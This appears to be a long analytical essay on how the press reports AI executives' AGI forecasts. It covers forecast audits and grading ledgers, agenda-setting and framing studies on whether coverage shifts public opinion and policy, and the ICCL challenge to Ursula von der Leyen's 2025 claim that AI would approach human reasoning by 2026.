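In September 2026 Marcus wrote that many people had noticed Musk's habit of moving his dates but that the media "very rarely calls him on it". His example was a report by The Information on Musk's predictions about a billion humanoid robots, each far more productive than a person. The report explained why Musk wanted to build the robots but did not evaluate the predictions. Marcus asked the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who called the robot forecast a "hallucination" and said that no humanoid robot at work anywhere was close to even 1% as productive as a human.

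Marcus wants reporters to look up an executive's earlier dates and ask why the errors are always in the direction that raises the share price. He says political reporters do this all the time. As exceptions in mainstream journalism, he names Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, who challenged Musk that summer, and Ronan Farrow, who challenged Altman in The New Yorker.

Novak (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview* that Minton Beddoes pressed Musk several times on what it would mean for humans to lose control of the world within ten years and how his companies would continue to exist. She also asked whether he still saw a 10% to 20% chance that AI would end humanity. That question held him to an earlier statement, though one about danger rather than a date. Novak thinks such questions explain why Musk had been avoiding normal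 journalists, and notes that he had cancelled a CNBC interview earlier in the month. If Novak is right, interviewers who ask about past statements risk losing the next interview, which may be why so few do it.

Marcus's other example is weaker. He called Heath's Time interview with Altman soft, citing Altman's claim that a year earlier he had not expected to be on a short path to superintelligence. Marcus objected that 13 months before, Altman had said GPT-5 could do anything a PhD could. But PhD-level ability is not superintelligence, so Altman could have meant both statements.

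Nobody has counted how often outlets revisit executives' forecasts, so "very rarely" is an impression. There are more exceptions than the two Marcus named. Electrek, Mashable and Newport's New Yorker article all revisited expired forecasts. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's mid-January podcast episode, *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026), also opened by recalling the Musk, Altman and code forecasts.

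These checks mostly came in year-end reviews, opinion pieces and specialist outlets. Someone who read about Musk's new date on Euronews would not have seen them. NDTV published the "bombshell" forecast in January. In June, it summarized a New York Times investigation into how often Musk misses his own deadlines. That context would have been more useful beside the forecast.

Follow-up coverage can also introduce mistakes, and it can drop hedges just as the original headlines can. The January podcast says Altman expected "fully autonomous AIs" in the workforce, which is more than he wrote, and gives Amodei until the end of 2025, at least three months more than he gave himself. It also dates Musk's forecast to nine months earlier, though he had made it to Tangen 21 months before the podcast. Electrek puts Musk's announcement of the "Singularity" in 2026 in one paragraph and in 2025 in another.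 These errors are small, but the misstatement of Altman's forecast makes him look more wrong than he was.

Axios had tried a different check in February 2025. It observed that technology leaders had promised incredible advances within a few years when ChatGPT arrived, and were promising the same two years later. This was a fair warning about forecasts in which the advances always stay a few years away, but Axios quoted only the new promises and gave no wording or dates from the earlier ones, so readers could not tell whether any particular leader had missed a deadline. Its evidence that progress had been unsteady included AI systems' trouble counting the letters in long words, which now looks like a poor guide to what they would soon be able to do.

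### Ledgers and audits

A public ledger that grades forecasts when they fall due could give reporters the record they lack. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed 12 forecasts in mid-August 2026. Five had been settled, and one of those was correct. The misses included Musk's prediction for 2025, Altman's prediction about agents and Amodei's 90% prediction.

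That percentage is very weak evidence about AI forecasts in general. The ledger's stated aim is to record the "loudest" predictions, and loud predictions are likely to be extreme. Even if its editors had drawn the five at random, one hit in five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 70%. The single hit came from a researcher, not an executive. It was Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

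Grading forecasts also involves choices. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that within five years deep learning would do better than radiologists, and that people should stop training them. The ledger lists this as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. The increase shows his advice was bad, but his forecast was about how well machines would read scans, which the number of radiologists doesn't measure. The ledger similarly lists Altman's forecast as a miss, although he only said "may". It includes the grading criteria, so readers can at least see where a testable forecast replaced a vague one.

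In *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?*, Greenberg and M. collected 43 of Musk's predictions whose deadlines had passed. NDTV reported that The New York Times searched more than 69,000 of his posts and public comments for business goals with a future date.

| | Greenberg and M. | The New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| What they counted | Predictions with a deadline that had passed | Business goals tied to a future deadline |
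| Number | 43 | 602 |
| Achieved on time | 16% | 19% |
| Late or never achieved | 84% | 35% |
| Impossible to verify | Left out | 33% |
| Not yet due | Left out | 13% |

The 16% and 19% are not directly comparable because they have different denominators. Of the goals that were already due and that the Times could verify, Musk achieved about 35% on time. The Times also counted goals that his companies had the power to meet, while Greenberg and his co-author left out predictions that Musk could very easily make come true.

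Neither result shows how good he is at forecasting AI. Only one of the 43 predictions was about AI (it was wrong), and predicting when a factory will open is a different kind of problem from predicting when a machine will be smarter than any human. The larger study's most relevant finding may be that 33% of the goals were too vague or too poorly documented to grade, even though they were business goals, which people can usually observe.

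In 2024 Musk wrote that he generally aims for the date with a 50% chance, so half his predictions should be late and half early. By that standard one missed forecast is not unusual, and only a long run of them shows that he is overconfident. The two audits found such a run. At Davos he ended by saying that people live better as optimists who turn out wrong than as pessimists who turn out right. He was giving advice about how to live, but a reporter could fairly ask whether he also applies it to his forecasts.

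### Todd's scoring of everyone else

In Todd's October 2026 scoring, company leaders did better than superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events. Reporters who checked only executives would get the opposite impression, that people who expect rapid progress are usually wrong. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted a score of only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

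The two records are compatible, partly because they cover different things. Todd could score revenue and test results to the nearest point, but nobody can score "smarter than any one human" that precisely. The way people count misses also matters. If a capability arrives in 2028, an executive who predicted 2026 was two years too early and a professor who predicted 2045 was 17 years too late. In January 2027, though, the executive's forecast would count as wrong while the professor's was still pending. When people count missed deadlines, they mark forecasts that are too early as wrong years before they can do the same for forecasts that are too late. Measuring how far each forecast was from the event would treat both kinds equally, but that is possible only after the event.

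Todd's rule, which stretches an executive's "six months" to as much as 18, suits Amodei's code forecast well if he meant the leading laboratories. It moves his outer limit of six months to September 2026, by which time AI was writing most of their code, though perhaps not 90% of it everywhere. The same factor of three would move Musk's deadline from the end of 2025 to the middle of 2029. For a forecast that long, the rule allows almost any outcome, so it shouldn't be used to defend missed dates for AGI.

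On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a forecaster reviewed predictions for 2025 that she had registered in a December 2024 survey with fixed questions. She had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. Her result matches Todd's on revenue but not on benchmarks, which suggests that 2025 and 2026 were rather different years. She could assess her predictions because someone had written down the questions, and how to settle them, a year in advance. None of the executives has published a similar self-assessment for these four forecasts.

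### Kokotajlo's revisions

After leaving OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote "AI 2027", an April 2025 scenario in which AI progress speeds up dramatically during 2027. In January 2026 he published later dates. He said openly that he had changed his mind because progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario, which makes coverage of the change useful to compare with coverage of Musk.

*Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported the revision on October 12, nine months after it happened. The headline and opening describe 2034 as the researcher's median date for AGI, the year by which he thought it was as likely as not to arrive. Further down, the article says he expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive around 2034. AGI and superintelligence are different events, and AGI would ordinarily come first. The article also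 compares 2034 with 2027, the year in the scenario's title, but a scenario describes one way events might go, and its author may think another year more likely.

Kokotajlo made his revised estimate of 2034 in January, eight months before GPT-6 Astra's release. Voss discusses Astra's September test results alongside the revision, so a reader might think Kokotajlo had seen them and still settled on 2034. The January estimate is weak evidence of what he expected by the end of 2026, after a year in which most forecasters had found that progress was faster than they had predicted.

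Musk and Kokotajlo each gave a later date for AGI than before, in the same month. Euronews reported Musk's date simply as a prediction, while Kokotajlo, who explained his change of mind, got a headline about pushing AGI back. Two stories can't establish that the press treats all revisions this way, but they create a bad incentive, because an executive can avoid such a headline by announcing the new date without mentioning the old one.

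### Whether anyone checks the sceptics

Nearly all the follow-ups above concern people who expected too much. Sceptics' errors are harder to report on, because many sceptical forecasts have no date by which they can be proved wrong. The AI Forecast Ledger lists LeCun's view that human-level AI is about a decade away as pending, and it will probably stay that way into the 2030s unless such a system arrives early.

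Old sceptical claims can also circulate unchecked. Voss's October 2026 article supports its case with the survey of 475 researchers that AFP had reported 19 months earlier, in March 2025. It also cites a 2024 remark by François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, that the industry's focus on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years. Voss dates both claims, which many reports don't do for executives' claims.

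The same article cites Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, Chollet's newest test, as some support for scepticism. Astra scored 99.9% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 62.7% in the standard one. The gap is a good reason to ask what the higher score measures. Still, the ARC Prize Foundation had reported in March 2026 that frontier models scored under 1%, so even the lower score is an enormous improvement in about six months.

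Marcus was right about Musk's 2025 date, and he has given others a way to check his views. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had worked at OpenAI, published ten challenges for AI. In early September 2026, Marcus thought AI had solved approximately none of them. He was judging his own list, and he wrote before Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, so someone else should reassess the list.

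Tim Dettmers, who studies the efficiency of AI hardware, put a date on his sceptical forecast. He predicted in December 2025 that progress would stall by 2027, because each generation of chips was delivering less for its cost. The record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, rose from 163 to 169 with Astra in September 2026, and Epoch AI reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had raised it to 174. On this measure, progress had not stalled by then. Reporters who revisit Musk's forecast at the end of 2027 could also revisit Dettmers's.

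## Whether coverage changes public opinion and the policy agenda

People who argue about credulous reporting often assume that news coverage changes what the public thinks or what governments do about AI. To demonstrate this, a researcher has to show that the coverage came before a change in opinion or political attention, and that something else, such as a product release, an accident or lobbying, did not cause the change.

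The effect of AI news on public opinion is hard to isolate because other possible causes are usually present at the same time. Ryazanov and colleagues found that media attention to AI rose tenfold in the six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Huge numbers of people also tried the chatbot during those months, and using it can change political views even without news coverage. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024), a preregistered experiment with 1,041 British adults of working age, found that direct exposure to generative AI made people like the technology more without making them feel more at risk from it. It also made them more supportive of progressive social policy.

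The effect of Altman's August 2026 forecast is also hard to isolate, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight days after Time published the forecast. A poll conducted between the two events might have picked up the forecast's effect. Comparing opinion in August with opinion in October would measure the combined effect of the forecast, the new model and Brockman's "AGI era".

### What agenda-setting research has found

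Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw published the founding study of agenda-setting in 1972. During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they asked 100 registered but undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what concerned them most, and compared the answers with the news those voters received. The issues that got the most coverage were largely the ones voters thought most important. McCombs and Shaw suggested that people learn how much importance to attach to an issue from how much space it gets and where the story appears.

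The match doesn't show who influenced whom. Editors may emphasise crime because readers already worry about it, or both may be reacting to a rise in burglaries. Shanto Iyengar and colleagues noted in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* (1982) that McCombs and Shaw had compared news and voters in one community at one time, and that researchers still disagreed about whether news shaped people's concerns or the reverse. They ran experiments instead, so that they could decide who saw which news.

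The political scientist Gary King and colleagues later ran such an experiment on real news. They persuaded small groups of American outlets to publish stories on an agreed subject in a randomly chosen week, and social media posts about that subject increased. Because the week was random, outside events can't easily explain the increase. The result is good evidence that news can start public discussion. However, Singh (2018), in *The Causal Link between News Framing and Legislation*, notes that the experiment created these conditions only briefly and for some readers.

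Policy also often influences news coverage, as the political scientists Christopher Wlezien and Stuart Soroka have argued. When a government raises its defence budget, for example, newspapers report the increase. *Power dynamics in AI discourse* (2025), a dissertation on Germany from 2012 to 2021, describes how German media discussion of AI changed once politicians began formulating AI policies. There was a burst of hype between 2018 and 2020, and discussion turned towards economic and political themes.

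The public can lead the press too. *What We Read, What We Search* (2018) compares how much attention each of 193 countries received from every other country's media and public. The researchers used a Granger test, which checks whether past values of one series help predict another. Public attention predicted media attention in 5,817 of the 37,056 pairs of countries, and media attention predicted public attention in 2,594. Neither number is large, and about 1,850 pairs would pass a single test of this kind by chance. The researchers also tried several time lags, which makes chance results more likely.

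Whether news influences politicians is a separate question, which researchers were late to study. Only 18 empirical studies had examined it by the mid-2000s, according to *Mass Media Effects and the Political Agenda*, and more than 30 followed between 2005 and 2015. Some of the early studies found strong influence and others found none. Walgrave and Van Aelst tried to explain this contradiction in *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* (2006) by proposing that the influence of news depends on circumstances such as the type of issue, the country, the period, and which media and political activity a researcher counts.

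The measured effect of AGI coverage depends heavily on which political activity researchers count. A legislator can ask a question about a front-page story the same afternoon, but passing a law takes months and a majority. Research on other subjects suggests that coverage prompts responses like questions much more easily than new laws. *Teen Fled Danger into the Arms of Death*, a study of Australian reporting on violence against women, cites earlier work in which media hype got issues onto the political agenda without necessarily changing policy.

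### Experiments with headlines about AI's dangers

The best-known experiment on AI headlines tests whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three runs of the experiment in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each treatment group read five headlines and their opening lines on one subject: catastrophe, immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in tone.

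The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed people's ratings. "Significant" means the result remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses being tested (the researchers had registered 69).

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing existential harm | +0.28 on a 5-point scale, significant | Not among the reported results | +0.25 on a 5-point scale, significant; +0.31 on a 10-point scale, not significant |
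| AI is capable of causing immediate harms | +0.18 on a 5-point scale, significant | Not among the reported results | +0.12 on a 5-point scale and +0.14 on a 10-point scale, neither significant |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact | Not measured | −0.42 on a 10-point scale, just short of significant | +0.11, not significant |
| Immediate harms are likely within ten years | Not measured | +0.36 on a 10-point scale, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

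The last three rows contain little evidence that headlines about extinction distracted people from immediate harms. Distraction would appear as negative numbers, and the only one, −0.42, did not recur in the larger June experiment. In February, the catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of immediate harm, perhaps because a frightening story about AI makes people warier of it in general. Participants in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

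The article's title slightly overstates its results. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction, but their experiments could have missed a small effect. Participants also rated each danger separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another. Legislators do have to choose, because a committee cannot use the same hours for both extinction and biased hiring software. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, research funding and the attention of regulators.

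### Experiments that change the date

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how people respond to forecasts somewhat like those AI executives make. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many occupations, from software engineers to nurses, by a different year for each group (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth received no timeline. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own and other people's jobs, said how worried they were, and rated several policies.

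UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that forecasts with shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss, or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but no change in the policies people wanted.

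UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about losing jobs. The researchers suggest that people may have found a distant date more believable. That is possible, but two groups may hardly differ even when one result is significant and the other narrowly falls short of significance. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, which is enough to detect a difference of roughly a sixth of a standard deviation most of the time, but a smaller effect could easily have been missed.

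The university's headline also overstates the finding. Menon and Zhang showed that a date barely changes how worried people are, which could be true whether people are already worried or calm. Other evidence suggests that many are worried. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about what AI and automation will do to jobs, and limited knowledge of the subject.

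One plausible reason for the weak effect is that the public already expected AGI early. In a 2018 survey described in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, Americans gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence would exist by 2026. By 2023 the median American adult expected AGI in two years, according to Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. Someone who expects AGI in 2025 has no reason to be alarmed by a forecast for 2026. The 2018 survey also predates the current run of executives' forecasts by years, so those forecasts can't have created the belief.

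The Sentience Institute's respondents expected "human-level" AI three years later than AGI, which suggests that many of them took AGI to mean something less capable than a human. They may have agreed with Altman's dates but had a much weaker system in mind.

Experts used to expect AI to develop more slowly than the public did. GovAI cites a study by Toby Walsh in which the median AI expert gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061, compared with 2039 for readers of a news article about AI. On hearing a prediction of 2027, an official advised by those experts would have had to revise their expectations much further than an ordinary voter would. If executives' predictions have an effect, it may be larger on officials than on the public, but Menon and Zhang's survey of the public does not measure the effect on officials.

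### One exposure and years of coverage

These experiments measure the effect of five more headlines, or one more short text, on top of everything people have already read. By 2024, the control groups had been exposed to more than a year of stories about ChatGPT. If that coverage had already convinced most people that AI was powerful and dangerous, five more headlines would change little, and the experiment would show a small effect because the earlier coverage had a large one.

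Experiments can also overstate the effects of coverage. Participants are paid to read a text and answer questions minutes later, whereas most people scroll past a headline and then see another that contradicts it. However, *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* cites a review of studies that followed people over time, which concluded that the effects of news framing persist beyond the first exposure. It is unknown how long people remember a predicted date for AGI.

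A better test would follow the same people for several years and record what they read and what they thought. Researchers have done this for other issues in Sweden. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) describes research by Adam Shehata and Jesper Strömbäck in which people came to see heavily covered issues as more important, with no such effect for issues that got little coverage. Ryazanov's team found that few articles about AI mentioned AGI in 2022 and 2023, so it would have been a lightly covered issue then. It gets much more attention now, so experiments from early 2024 may be a weaker guide to the effect of coverage in late 2026.

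### When news and legislators' attention move together

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compares the timing of AI news with the timing of legislators' interest in AI in the United States from 2017 to 2019. Schiff collected 5,773 New York Times articles that mentioned artificial intelligence, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 4.9 million tweets by the public with an AI hashtag, and counted each by week.

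Interest in AI was growing everywhere in those years, so the three series would have risen together even if none affected the others. Schiff used a statistical model (ARIMA) to account for each series' own trend and momentum, and then check whether unusually busy weeks in one went with unusually busy weeks in another.

| When attention rose by one standard deviation in | Change in the same week | Statistically significant? |
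|---|---|---|
| Public tweets | Congress +22.4% | Yes |
| The New York Times | Congress +13.1% | Yes |
| Congress | The New York Times +8.5% | Yes |
| Congress | Public tweets +2.4% | Yes |
| The New York Times | Public tweets −0.1% | No |
| Public tweets | The New York Times +0.9% | No |

The 13.1% increase amounts to 0.87 more tweets a week from all of Congress. Schiff calculated the percentage from a baseline of 6.66 tweets a week, but 1,477 tweets over three years average more than nine a week, which would make the increase about 9%. The table also does not support the classic theory that newspapers influence Congress by first arousing the public, because more coverage in the Times was not associated with more tweets from the public.

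When attention rises at both the Times and Congress in the same week, it's unclear which rose first. Schiff therefore ran a second model, a vector autoregression, which includes all three series and tests whether the previous two weeks of one predict the current week of another. In this model, public attention still predicted later attention in Congress and accounted for about 9% to 10% of its variation. The effect of the Times on Congress was borderline, and the margin of error included zero.

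Neither model includes product launches, accidents or lobbying, so Schiff warns against reading the results as causal. He still thinks it plausible that little besides the media, the public and other policymakers brings AI to policymakers' attention. That seems optimistic, since lobbyists can reach members of Congress directly. His "public" is people who use an AI hashtag, many of whom probably work in technology. His data end three years before ChatGPT, so they measure attention to AI in general rather than to predicted dates for AGI.

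Singh makes the bolder claim that news is a causal precursor to federal legislation across a wider range of subjects. The claim rests on Granger tests, which show only that the volume of news helps predict later laws. Newspapers cover a bill while Congress is debating it, often for a year or more before it passes, so their articles would predict the law even if no legislator had read them.

An experiment on legislators avoids this problem. Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email state legislators' offices (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). More than 7,300 offices received a message, according to the abstract of the journal article, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*. Some messages told a story about AI, some gave expert information and some only introduced the organisation. The researchers measured engagement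 by recording whether anyone clicked on the material or signed up for a webinar. Stories increased engagement by 30% compared with the basic introduction, according to an extract in The Living Library, and worked about as well as expert information.

So a story can get a legislative office's attention, at least enough for a click. The emails came from a think tank, not a newspaper, and a click doesn't show that a legislator would vote differently. Still, this is the only one of these studies that randomly assigned messages about AI to legislators. A newsroom could not randomly assign Altman's forecasts, but a think tank could easily send some offices a forecast with a date and others the same text without it.

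### Whether AGI talk crowds out other policy

Two groups of critics claim a larger effect than any of this research has measured. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues that talk of AGI adds "a veneer of inevitability" to discussion of AI by suggesting that if one company doesn't build it, another will. In the institute's view, this gives governments an excuse for inaction while existing AI systems affect their citizens, and it sidelines people such as nurses and parents who know how those systems work in hospitals and schools. The institute also describes both the Biden and Trump administrations as enablers that used investment and executive power to push American companies ahead. This is consistent with its complaint about inaction, since a government can promote an industry while declining to regulate it.

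The institute supports this mainly with statements by executives and officials, including Klein's interview with Buchanan. Those statements show that people in power talk about AGI as though it were coming, but governments may have had other reasons to promote AI. In one of the institute's own examples, the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative in the 1980s, hoping for military advantages and worried about Japan, long before anyone in government spoke of AGI. More recently, *Looking through a policy window* finds that US federal AI policy gave growing attention to ethics but fitted it into a traditional innovation strategy. Forecasts of AGI may have strengthened a preference that governments already had.

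Menon and Zhang's experiment partly tests the inevitability argument. If a near date made people feel that AI could not be stopped, support for limiting automation might have fallen among those who read "2026", but it did not. A fairer test would ask people directly whether they think governments can still influence how AI develops.

Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions, makes a more specific accusation in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He argues that AI executives direct attention to a future harm, whereas the tobacco industry asked for more research into a present one. He points out that a US government document from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. In 2023 executives signed two open letters about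 catastrophic danger, and that September the Commission's president repeated words from one of them. He adds that Musk and other executives who had called for a pause in developing new models did not pause.

Kayser-Bril points to a sequence of events and a change in what politicians said, which is more evidence than many critics offer. He has less evidence that warnings drew attention away from documented harms. Politicians can add extinction to a list of risks without removing anything from it, so he would need to show that attention to discrimination or deepfakes fell, or at least grew more slowly than it otherwise would have.

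The limited evidence mostly does not show displacement. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied the European Parliament's documents from 2020 to 2024, when it was negotiating the EU's AI Act. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an account from CAIS, the German research centre where Goldmann works, reports that the Parliament's narratives about AI stayed largely the same even after ChatGPT's release. The Parliament continued to express confidence that politics could govern AI and to call for coordinated regulation. The law could still have been weakened, though, because lobbyists can win a concession in a single clause without changing how the Parliament talks about AI.

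The Swedish debate moved in the opposite direction from the one Kayser-Bril describes. Bruinsma and colleagues read 74 newspaper opinion pieces about AI published up to October 2023 and found a growing emphasis on concrete, short-term risks from 2022 onwards. Academics wrote 31 of the pieces, people from companies 15 and politicians 14. The sample is small, and we can't infer who persuades ministers from who writes opinion pieces. But if industry warnings had taken over the Swedish debate, these pieces should show some sign of it.

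Kayser-Bril suggests that politicians and journalists probably found extinction easier to relate to than statistical bias. The emails to American legislators give some reason to think this can change. One of the stories Schiff and Schiff used in them was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. His arrest gives legislators an example of statistical bias that they can easily picture.

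ChatGPT may explain much of both the hype about AI and the warnings of existential risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that the chatbot attracted investment and public interest, and that faster development then made more people worry about existential risk. The paper adds that even if the warnings did increase hype, critics would still have to show that hype reduces the effort put into addressing present harms.

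Others reply to Kayser-Bril that much of the industry never gave these warnings. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia told The New Yorker that he had never worried about the technology. Altman did give warnings, but he wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. By late 2023, when he had far more to gain from a distraction, he was saying that he didn't think everyone would go extinct. Google, OpenAI and Meta also opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, which counts against the idea that the industry wanted lawmakers to concentrate on catastrophe.

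This reply makes an industry-wide strategy unlikely. It is weaker against the narrower charge that a few companies benefit from warnings that keep regulators talking about distant dangers and voluntary promises, while opposing any binding law that would follow. The warnings could affect a legislature's use of time in the same way whether they are sincere or cynical.

The reply also barely addresses the AI Now Institute's argument, which concerns AGI seeming inevitable as well as dangerous. Huang dismisses the dangers, yet he told investors in 2026 that one could say AGI had been achieved for many tasks. An executive who promises risk-free AGI may do more to make regulation seem unnecessary than one who warns of its dangers.

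Legislative records could help settle the matter. A researcher could count the hours that committees in several countries spent on discrimination, deepfakes, jobs and extinction before and after the open letters of 2023, then compare countries where newspapers covered the letters heavily with countries where they gave them little coverage. If time spent on present harms fell most where coverage was heaviest, that would be much better evidence for Kayser-Bril's claim of displacement than a list of documents and speeches.

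## How chief executives' claims reached a speech by the European Commission president

In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, which proposes the EU's laws and budget, made a prediction about AI in a speech. When the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked what the prediction was based on, the Commission cited three chief executives and a professor.

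### The sentence and the argument around it

On May 20, von der Leyen spoke about the EU's next seven-year budget (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025). She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

The Commission president used the prediction to argue for a more flexible EU budget. Officials had designed the current budget in 2019 and 2020 and committed 90% of it from the start. Less than 4% was flexible, which she called far too little for a world where nobody knows what will happen next. Her examples of this uncertainty included AI and natural disasters. Right after the AI prediction, she said it was impossible to determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget.

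The Commission president's argument for a budget that officials could redirect depended only on expectations having changed. If AI had stalled in 2025, such a budget would still have been useful, perhaps more so. But she gave a year for her prediction, and her only hedge was the word "expect".

The Commission president never mentioned AGI or superintelligence (AI well beyond the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks). She also didn't say who had expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2050. That date is close to older survey estimates for "high-level machine intelligence", which is a much stronger capability.

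### What the Commission cited

ICCL made its request under the EU's access-to-documents rules and waited about three months for an answer, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). The Commission attributed the estimate to its departments' professional knowledge and to scientific literature, and cited Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei, Jensen Huang and Sam Altman. Combs (2025) reports in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that the Commission supplied quotations as well as sources.

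Neither account reproduces the quotations, dates them or states whether the Commission took them from news stories or from the speakers' own websites, so the role of the press is unproven. Officials could have read Amodei's forecast in a newspaper, heard it on a podcast or heard it directly from him.

The table compares von der Leyen's sentence with some well-known forecasts that two of the executives had made by then. Nothing shows that these are the statements the Commission cited.

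| Speaker | Expected date | Hedge | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, January 2025 | During Trump's term, which ends in January 2029 | "Probably" | AGI |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Two or three years, so 2027 or 2028 | "Relatively confident" | Better than people at almost everything |
| Amodei, quoted by AFP in March 2025 | 2026 at the earliest | "Could", "as early as" | AGI |
| Von der Leyen, May 2025 | 2026 | None beyond "expect" | Approaches human reasoning |

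Only Amodei's forecast, which AFP quoted, gives the same year as the Commission president's speech. If the Commission relied on it, someone turned his earliest date into the expected one and dropped both of his hedges. The forecast would also have gained credibility, because it now came from a public official with no AI company to promote. But her claim about what AI would be able to do was more modest than his. Huang's remark that AGI had arrived "for many tasks" came in 2026, too late to have been a source for the speech.

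The Commission's answer is good evidence of what it was prepared to offer as support for the sentence, but weaker evidence of what the speechwriter had read in May, because an official who receives such a request may have to find sources for a line that a colleague wrote from memory.

RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* reports that, according to ICCL, ChatGPT generated at least one of the links in the Commission's reply. L'Indipendente overstated the case when it took this as a sign that the EU uses chatbots to develop its official statements. Such a link suggests that somebody searched with ChatGPT, but not that the chatbot wrote the reply, let alone the speech. If the search took place after ICCL's request arrived, the statement it turned up may have had no influence on von der Leyen, though the official might have been looking for something that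 colleagues had read in the spring.

ICCL complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. The Brussels Times' *Artificial intelligence* lists the Commission's rules for staff, which forbid them to "directly replicate the output of a generative AI model in public documents". It is debatable whether this covers a link in a reply to one applicant. The Commission told RTÉ that it had its own GPT tool, always had a human oversee its use of AI and had updated its guidelines that May. A year later, the Ombudsman described three ongoing inquiries into AI in the EU administration, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. None was about this complaint.

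### The open letter

On November 10, 2025, ICCL published an open letter from 73 scientists in Europe, Britain and North America, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). More than 200 academics had signed it by November 14. The first signatories included psychologists, sociologists and ethicists as well as AI scientists, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*, although RTÉ called them AI scientists. The range of fields is reasonable because the dispute is about human reasoning.

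The signatories asked von der Leyen to retract the statement, evaluate companies' marketing claims diligently and seek impartial scientific evidence. In a passage reproduced in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, they wrote that she had relied on Amodei, Huang and Altman, whose statements were "driven by profit-motive and ideology rather than empirical evidence and formal proof". They feared that repeating such claims would damage the Commission's ability to assess the companies it regulates.

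Their list of the people she had relied on left out Bengio, a professor who has warned about AI's dangers since 2023 and whose view is therefore harder to dismiss as marketing. The Commission's sources were still unbalanced, since the other three lead companies that profit from high expectations of AI. An official looking for scientific opinion could also have cited a survey, reported by AFP two months before the speech, whose respondents were largely sceptical about AGI.

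The demand for "formal proof" is too strict, because no forecast can be formally proved, including a sceptic's forecast that human-level AI will arrive in 2060. The signatories' request for independent verification was more reasonable, and the Commission could have sought it from forecasters or from researchers with no stake in the companies.

### The Commission's answer

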